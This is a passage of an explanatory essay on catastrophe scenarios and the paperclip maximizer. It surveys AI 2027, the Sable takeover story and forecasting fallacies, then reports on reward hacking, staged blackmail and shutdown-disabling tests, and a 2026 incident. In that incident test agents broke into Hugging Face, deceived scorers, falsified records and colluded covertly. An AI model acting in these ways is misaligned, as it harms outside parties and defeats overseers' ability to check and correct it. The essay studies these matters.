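Zador questioned whether pressing the button was the best plan, since killing people invites retaliation. If pressing it gives the robot a probability *r* of being destroyed before it delivers the coffee, it should press only when *r* is smaller than *p*. Zador compared the killer robot to someone who solves X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but unnatural. Russell replied that pressing was optimal in the model he had defined, which is true but does not address Zador's doubt about richer models. A better reply is that *r* falls as the robot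 gets stronger, so the threat of retaliation would deter only a robot that people could defeat.

The most useful part of the exchange was about a real system. LeCun said that Facebook had corrected a bad objective several years earlier, when it stopped maximising clicks. Russell answered that this supported his own argument, because a company full of clever people had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions. LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people had noticed the side effects and dealt with them. The episode counts against LeCun's claim that only very stupid people would make such a mistake, but it supports his claim that people can fix one, at least in a system that does not resist.

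The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who was trying to mediate, suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem and that Russell would not accept the remaining risk. LeCun doubted that the discussion was worth having yet. He wrote that until somebody had at least the beginning of a design for such a machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels".

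### A catastrophe without a villain

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, wrote *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) to replace the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise. His essay has no single machine in it and no moment when the disaster begins.

In the first half, AI makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but not at reaching the goals they care about. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than to help him work out whether he should. Companies, police forces and legislators gradually hand decisions to systems that pursue the measurable goals. People get richer for a while and have only a vague sense that something has gone wrong. Human reasoning becomes less and less able to change where society is heading.

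In the second half, developers train systems by searching through enormous numbers of possibilities and keeping those that perform well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, because performing well is a good way to get influence. If developers reward systems for seeming nice, influence-seeking ones learn to seem nice. They behave well until a war, a cyberattack or some other shock makes a breakdown impossible to reverse. Christiano did not know how common such systems would be, but he saw some reason for comfort because developers improve systems gradually and might get something roughly right before any system was sophisticated enough to pretend.

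This is close to Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip maximizer, in which the machine waits, but it starts from ordinary institutions. Some readers found it so ordinary that they wondered what was new. One asked whether it described a future catastrophe or current events. Another asked why AI would make these problems worse, given that human organisations already chase what is easy to measure.

Other readers missed how bad the ending was. In its account of the essay, Vox described people becoming irrelevant and took "influence" to mean mainly persuasiveness. Carl Shulman complained that the wording misled people into imagining a future without robot armies. Christiano agreed that robot armies were an important part of the essay's second half, and said he had meant "influence" to include control of the military. But he was reluctant to emphasise them because he thought people would have lost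 control well before any robots started killing.

Audiences can also bring the cartoon back in their questions. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano described a world where very few humans understand the most important domains. Somebody asked whether he pictured the AIs as very clever "little green men" who do our work for us and then turn nasty. He said that seemed a reasonable mental image, depending on what one associated with little green men.

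In *The case for Terminator analogies*, the columnist Matthew Yglesias concluded that advocates should stop resisting comparisons to *The Terminator*. He wrote that people who worry about alignment seem to dislike being told that they are basically talking about the film, and that their dislike had always bothered him. The film gives ordinary audiences a way into the subject, which Christiano's essay does not. But it also brings back the idea of a malicious AI, which Bostrom had introduced the paperclip example to remove.

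### A forecast with dates in it

*AI 2027*, published online in April 2025, supplies the details that Christiano left out. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns. He wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, month by month as its AI systems take over more and more of its research. Chinese spies steal one model. Staff then find evidence that a later one, Agent-4, is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to slow down.

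The story has two endings. In one, the company races on, and in 2030 the AIs, which no longer need people, kill nearly all of them with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and regains control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

Yoshua Bengio recommended "AI 2027", saying that nobody has a crystal ball but that this kind of writing can help people notice important questions. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had read it. Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times that the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus admired the storytelling but thought the reasoning was thin.

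The most detailed criticism came from the blogger titotal, who examined the model behind the dates. The model projected how quickly the length of tasks AI can do would grow. In one version, each doubling took less time than the last, so the curve reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it started. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. Critics could not have checked the paperclip maximizer this way, because it has no dates.

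The title of AI 2027 also caused trouble. Kokotajlo and his colleagues had explained that 2027 was roughly their single most likely year and that their median estimates were later. When Kokotajlo said in late 2025 that progress was running somewhat behind the scenario, some people still treated this as a failed prediction, which nobody could have said about Bostrom's paperclip factory. Readers are far more likely to take a detailed scenario literally than a toy example. Kokotajlo and his colleagues also have less right to complain when that happens, because they meant the scenario partly as a forecast.

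### Parables and Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares's book of September 2025, uses both cartoonish examples and realistic stories. It introduces its arguments with short parables, including one about birdlike aliens that have evolved to care that the number of stones in a nest is prime, and find it hard to believe that an intelligent species might not. Like the paperclip maximizer, the parable illustrates the orthogonality thesis, but here the arbitrary goal seems obvious to the characters who hold it.

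The middle of the book tells a single story, "One Extinction Scenario". During a long run on hard mathematical problems, an AI called Sable, built by the company Galvanic, works out that it wants things its makers do not. It smuggles out a copy of itself, gathers money and human helpers, and arranges the release of a virus that gives people cancer. The survivors need AI to design their treatments and do the work of the sick, until Sable no longer needs humans. Yudkowsky and Soares present the details as guesswork. They compare humanity to a player facing a much stronger chess program, who cannot predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

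David Shariatmadari, in the Guardian, found the book's case clear but its conclusions hard to accept. Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, disliked its style and compared following its tangents to being shut in a room with annoying students on their first mushroom trip. In the Atlantic, Adam Becker called the argument unserious and thought such warnings help the AI industry by exaggerating what it can build.

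Reviewers who took the danger seriously also had doubts. Alexander thought well of the general argument but less of the Sable story, which relies on a new technique to give the AI a sudden leap in ability. He was not a neutral judge, because he had co-written a rival scenario in which progress comes in steps. In the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier objected that the book depends on such a leap without properly defending it. Their complaint is more damaging than Marche's because it concerns a premise rather than the tone. Telling it as a story also made the premise easier to spot, since a story has to say what happens next.

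Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, had already published the argument without Sable in *The Problem* (2024), as a series of claims. *The Problem* argues that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building it would then be lethally dangerous. MIRI concludes that with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. A list like this has no plot to criticise, but readers will probably ask how the extinction would happen.

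### September 2026: "very difficult to convey"

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought that question to a large audience. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity before 2030. Within days, the announcement had more than 100 million views.

Coxon's posts did not contain a scenario. The passage quoted by Fortune (2026) lists what such systems would soon be able to do: "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called the word doom "kind of silly" and pointed to industry leaders who have said on record that human extinction is possible. He was asking people to trust the experts' alarm, an approach similar to the appeal to expert opinion that came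 last in the AI Impacts poll.

People then asked Coxon how it would happen. He said he needed to work on explaining this and added, "Unfortunately it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios," according to *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. The story also quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He said the arguments for catastrophe "don't really hold water", called them "sci-fi", and thought they appealed to "a certain childish style of thinking". He also suspected that AI laboratories liked them because they help with recruitment.

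Advocates draw criticism whether or not they give details. LeCun called Russell's toy robot moronic, and critics call detailed stories science fiction. But an advocate who gives no details appears to be dodging the question or, as LeCun put it, arguing about angels. Russell answered in 2019 that people can see that a bad objective would be a problem without knowing how a more capable system would achieve it. This is logically sound, but it is unlikely to satisfy someone who doubts that the system could achieve its objective at all.

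The Associated Press tried to fill the gap with four scenarios. Two of them are quite concrete, and in both of those people do most of the harm:

- **Nuclear war.** Researchers at RAND, Kahn's old employer, had concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems. Many AI researchers worry more about people using AI against their enemies.
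- **Bioweapons.** RAND's scenario has new pathogens spreading in several places at once, but humans plan and carry out the attack.
- **Runaway AI.** The machine harms people because they are in the way of its goal. The illustration is the paperclip maximizer.
- **A takeover of the internet.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of this within months and cause billions of dollars in damage. Some experts find it far-fetched, and it would not necessarily kill everyone.

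The concrete scenarios are easier to believe partly because they leave out the claim the paperclips illustrate, which is that a machine could turn against people without anyone wanting it to. When the article reaches that claim, it returns to the example of the paperclip factory. It also presents the paperclips as an example of Bostrom's "false utopia", which his paper describes as a separate and subtler failure.

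Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn't?*, gives reasons to doubt that Coxon's warning drew such a large audience because it told no story. Jan Leike's very similar resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million, though neither told a story. Lichtenberg thinks the difference was timing, since voters had turned against data centres during 2026. By September, 64 per cent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll opposed building them rapidly.

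He also draws on Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a belief seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right. Support from colleagues probably also helped. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. But Hinton had given similar odds in 2023, when far fewer people were ready to listen.

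### Five steps at 70 per cent

Adding detail to a story makes it less likely to come true, however well it is written. If a story needs five things to happen, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 17 per cent chance (0.7⁵). Christiano acknowledged this near the end of his essay, writing that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely".

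People often judge a detailed story more likely than a simpler one. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second outcome cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.47 per cent for the second and 0.14 per cent for the first. Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper named this error the conjunction fallacy. The invasion supplies a cause, which makes the break in relations easier to imagine.

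A story like Sable's can therefore seem more probable than the bare claim that AI might kill everyone, even though it must be less probable. A critic who notices this is right to discount the vividness, but would be wrong to treat the chance of the story as the chance of the catastrophe. If Sable's exact story had a 17 per cent chance, the chance of extinction would be at least 17 per cent, since other stories end the same way.

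Multiplying the probabilities of steps can also mislead. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People sometimes commit it by forgetting to raise the later probabilities after assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded. If each of the five steps has a 70 per cent chance, the total is 17 per cent, but if success at the first raises each of the others to 90, the total is 46 per cent.

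The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to avoid both errors in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022). He described the danger in general steps, without a fictional AI like Sable, and warned that this was "not the only version" of the worry. One step is that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and have advanced abilities. He originally gave the six steps probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 per cent, each assuming the ones before it, which multiply to about 5 per cent. He later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Readers can dispute any of the six numbers, which is harder to do with a parable. But the machine-learning researchers in Gates's study ranked his talk on the same subject last of eight.

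Advocates usually reply that a scenario is one path among many. This is a good reply, but extra paths raise the total probability only at the steps where they differ. Suppose the first three of the five steps are common to every story: somebody builds a capable enough machine, it acquires a goal that leaves people out, and nobody corrects it in time. At 70 per cent each, their combined chance is 34 per cent. Suppose also that the last two steps, the seizure of power and the killing, could happen in three independent ways, each with a 49 per cent chance (two steps at 70 per cent). The total then rises from 17 to about 30 per cent, and no number of further ways could raise it above 34.

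LeCun's list of safeguards has the same structure in reverse. If each of his five protections had a 70 per cent chance of working and they failed independently, all five would fail only about once in 400 times. But a machine clever enough to get round one would probably get round others too, so the real chance of all five failing would be higher. Most of the disagreement over both lists is about what their items have in common. A second or third ending may win over a reader who finds Sable's virus implausible, but it will not move LeCun, who mainly doubted that anyone would build such a machine without safeguards.

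## Do AI systems now behave like the example?

LeCun doubted that anyone would build a powerful machine with a bad objective and no safeguards. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, because they were trying to pass a test. Nobody had told them to break in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the agents could do.

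The paperclip maximizer pursues a narrow goal without limit, uses means its designers didn't want, resists correction and is indifferent to harm. How closely current AI systems resemble it depends on which of these features is compared. Real systems showed some of them long before 2026.

### The boat that went in circles

In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players assume the aim is to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the agent learned only from the points. It found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

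The agent was reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure of success in a way the designers did not intend. Like the linear agent in the factory arithmetic, it gained as much from each extra target as from the last, so it had no reason to stop. But it had found this strategy by trial and error and had no information about its designers, who only had to change the points to correct it.

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI cited this old work and acknowledged that reward hacking occurs in every leading language model. In one recent training example from the report, an agent had to recreate a piece of software by testing inputs against a hidden original. It obtained the original and submitted a copy, and the training process rewarded it. In another, an agent had to publish a post whose update time read noon on 22 April 2025, on a website that offered no way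 to set the time. It took control of the machine it was working on and changed the time there. OpenAI noted that people often want a clever agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from reward hacking during training.

Cheating of this kind is fairly common. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6 per cent, according to the blogger Zvi's post *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. In at least half of its attempts, Sol noticed the rule it was breaking.

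### Blackmail in an invented company

The boat agent could not have resisted its designers, but in 2025 Anthropic tested whether its models would do harm to avoid being replaced. The model played an assistant at an invented company and could read company emails, which implied that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for replacing it was having an affair. Simon Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 would "often attempt to blackmail the engineer" by threatening to reveal the affair.

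Anthropic then ran such tests on 16 models, including some from other companies. VentureBeat reported that leading models chose blackmail between 65 and 96 per cent of the time when they faced both replacement and a conflict over their goals. This looks like the self-preservation that Bostrom's argument predicts.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, warned against reading the results that way. It compared research on "scheming" AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Herb Terrace, who had taught a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, later analysed recordings of the lessons and found that the trainers had unknowingly prompted the signs.

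Summerfield and colleagues thought that the blackmail scenario prompted the models in a similar way. Anthropic itself said that the scenario closed off other ways of reaching the goal and put the model under strong pressure. Summerfield and colleagues compared the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster is no evidence of how he behaves offstage. The test therefore shows that a model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often it would do so in ordinary use.

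They made a related criticism of tests in which models, told to finish a set of maths problems and to shut themselves down, sometimes disabled the shutdown. The instructions conflict, so a model may follow either one. Nobody would see a threat to humanity if a model wavered in the same way after a researcher told it to recommend one dessert and also said that another was better.

Summerfield and colleagues also answered objections they expected from other researchers:

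- **One example is enough to reveal a worst case.** They replied that a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and only repeated observation can settle which.
- **A model that can scheme is dangerous whether or not it tends to.** They agreed that there is some risk, but thought it a lesser one, because people can tell a fully compliant model what to do.
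- **Scheming can be part of following instructions.** They replied that this would be much less worrying than a model forming malign goals of its own, and would not deserve the name.

The critics' last answer is weaker against the paperclip example than against the research they were criticising. If models do harm because they follow an instruction too single-mindedly, with no malign goal of their own, they are doing what Bostrom warned about. The criticism is stronger on frequency, because a 96 per cent rate in a scenario built to produce blackmail cannot be used to estimate how often models would blackmail someone in a real office.

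Anthropic has since changed its training. According to its *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. The developers could correct the behaviour because they still controlled the training, which Bostrom's machine would not have allowed. But this is only one test, and *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

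Anthropic believes the original cause of the blackmail was "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. If so, the models partly learned the behaviour from stories about AI, which supports the comparison with an actor. But a model with access to real emails could do as much damage playing a villain as it could acting for its own reasons.

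### What the agents were after

The Hugging Face incident happened while OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI agent can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. Researchers had not written a menacing story for the agents to act in. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work without access to the internet or the other agents.

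Some of the tasks appear to be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. After agents found a way to leave one another messages, those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

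METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research had spent six days at OpenAI. In July, Fortune (2026) had instead described the agents as searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

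Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Many held back from using it because they had inferred from a paper about the test that a scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had obtained the flag improperly. METR understood that OpenAI had not built this check into its version, so the flag alone would have passed. The agents spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected, and on 11 July they turned to Hugging Face for clues about it.

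METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Their written reasoning showed that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or login credentials. METR estimated that the main motive was the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. These figures are rough, because AI agents did the sorting and METR had no time to check it in detail. What a model writes while working may also not fully explain its actions, as Summerfield and colleagues had pointed out. OpenAI's report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

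In METR's account, the incident is surprisingly close to the version of the paperclip machine that Bostrom described to Miles. That machine has already made its fixed number of clips but builds a giant counting device in case it has miscounted. Similarly, the agents already had the flag when they broke into another company to make sure it would count.

Invented numbers show why a small doubt could be enough. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and that the attack would raise this to 6 per cent. If it cares only about passing, it joins the attack. If it also regards breaking into someone else's systems as a loss worth 0.05 of a pass, it stays out, because the attack would gain it only 0.01. The agents therefore did not need a strong motive to attack Hugging Face if their objection to doing so was very weak.

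### Feature by feature

| Feature | Paperclip maximizer | Boat agent, 2016 | Staged blackmail, 2025 | Hugging Face incident, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow goal | Only paperclips | Only points | A goal the researchers supplied | Passing a test, along with helping other agents |
| Unwanted means | Takes over the planet | Circles a lagoon | Blackmail, with other routes closed | Breaking into another company |
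| Resistance to correction | Fights shutdown and changes to its goal | None | Threatened the engineer replacing it | Deceived automated checks; little sign of resisting shutdown |
| Indifference to harm | Complete | Complete, inside a game | Unclear, as the model may have been playing a part | Partial: some agents had scruples, which rarely stopped them |
| Unlimited appetite | Yes | Yes, inside a game | No sign of it | No: a task ends once the agent passes |

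The agents' interest in infrastructure and credentials is the clearest case of instrumental convergence in the incident. Access is useful for almost any task, so many agents gathered it without a definite plan for using it. One that became a leading coordinator of the attack wrote that the records "could have novel exploration" and that it could help the "broader ecosystem". But each agent wanted only a pass, and a planet's worth of resources would not have improved on that.

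Unlike a paperclip maximizer, some of the agents showed concern about harm. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another could have shut down Hugging Face's machines but chose not to on ethical grounds, though it kept using credentials it had no right to. A third asked the group whether it could email a researcher for access to private data, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be manipulation. But METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

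The evidence on correcting AI systems is mixed. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on an internal service. On 27 June a security alert led staff to another case, but those on call advised against stopping the test. After the service crashed, OpenAI took it offline on 5 July, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Nobody had corrected the agents' habit of leaving messages, and by the next day they had found a new way to do it. OpenAI attributes this partly to training, because the main model had learned during a period when an earlier message board was available.

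The agents also falsified parts of their own records, but their reasoning was nearly always about fooling automatic scorers and security checks, and rarely about fooling people. When Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July, some of the agents METR quotes thought it was a fault and waited. None of the agents METR studied alerted a human to what was happening. Whether they would have resisted being switched off is unknown, because nobody tried to switch them off while they were watching for it.

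Bostrom and Yudkowsky described a single machine, but here more than a thousand agents divided up the work. Gans had argued that a paperclip AI would be afraid to create powerful assistants because they would turn on it. The agents at OpenAI had different tasks but mostly cooperated. They shared discoveries freely, and METR saw no sign of free-riding. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could only help the others. One with almost no chance of passing wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI thinks this cooperation carried over from training that rewarded models for working together.

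The source of the agents' goals fits Yudkowsky's version of the example better than Bostrom's. Nobody instructed the agents to pass by any means. OpenAI says that cheating and looking for ways around restrictions became more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the incident, because they sometimes earned rewards. METR did not investigate the training, so this rests on OpenAI's account. The goal the agents acquired was still close to the one OpenAI intended, unlike the goal in Yudkowsky's example, which leads to a universe of meaningless squiggles.

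Scott Alexander mentions a minor behavior that is closer to those examples: GPT-5.1 silently used a calculator to add 1+1 on about 5 per cent of unrelated queries, apparently because training had rewarded using the calculator. Nobody wanted this, and it served no purpose. It was also harmless, perhaps because the model wasn't making large-scale plans to do more sums.

Unlike the paperclip machine, the models may also respond well to instructions. OpenAI tested its usual product settings, including a prompt that tells the model to stay within bounds, and found that attempts to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself. If they hold up, an ordinary request prevented most of the attempts, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that cares about only one thing. The incident would also be weaker evidence about products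 in daily use than about models running without such instructions.

### Rogue or obedient?

Many headlines called the agents "rogue". In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward objected: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." He thought it had simply cheated. According to Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, the incident showed "obedience, not rebellion", because the agents served goals assigned by people and had none of their own. Responsibility therefore stays with the people who set the goals.

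In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander replied to this kind of argument by saying that the paperclip maximizer was also "only doing what it was told". He is right that the AI in the original example can obey and still cause disaster. But "obedience" doesn't quite describe what happened here, since one agent had written that "the user only authorizes target server" and not Hugging Face's systems. The agents were trying to pass the test, but they knowingly broke its terms.

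Alexander wrote that the paperclip story had been "something of a whipping boy" among AI safety researchers for the past five years. Some thought language models had made it obsolete, because a model that imitates people has no goals of its own and will be nice if told to imitate somebody nice. "AI 2027", which Alexander co-wrote, had predicted that training models to complete long tasks would bring goals back, and he saw the incident as a textbook case. He has a stake in that prediction, but OpenAI's later account of the training broadly supports it. He also listed mitigating factors, such as that a hacking test naturally suggests hacking. He borrowed the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a truly rogue one, which has escaped its servers and is working to evade human control, and put this incident in the milder category.

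People inside the industry used stronger language. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "this is the least scifi the world will ever be." His colleague Micah Carroll said that if the incident did not convince people that misalignment would be a key concern, he did not know what would. Ajeya Cotra, a METR investigator, called it "a major warning shot" in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence and thought it might be the last. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

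People who already worried about misalignment could now point to an event instead of a thought experiment. It is harder to show that the event changed anyone else's mind. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to turn off their systems quickly in emergencies, including a "loss of control scenario". Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a new version of a bill that would require safety audits and incident reports. Alexander cautioned that it was too soon to attribute either bill to the hack.

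Walsh and the Associated Press were both still explaining the paperclip scenario to readers in September, two months after the attack.
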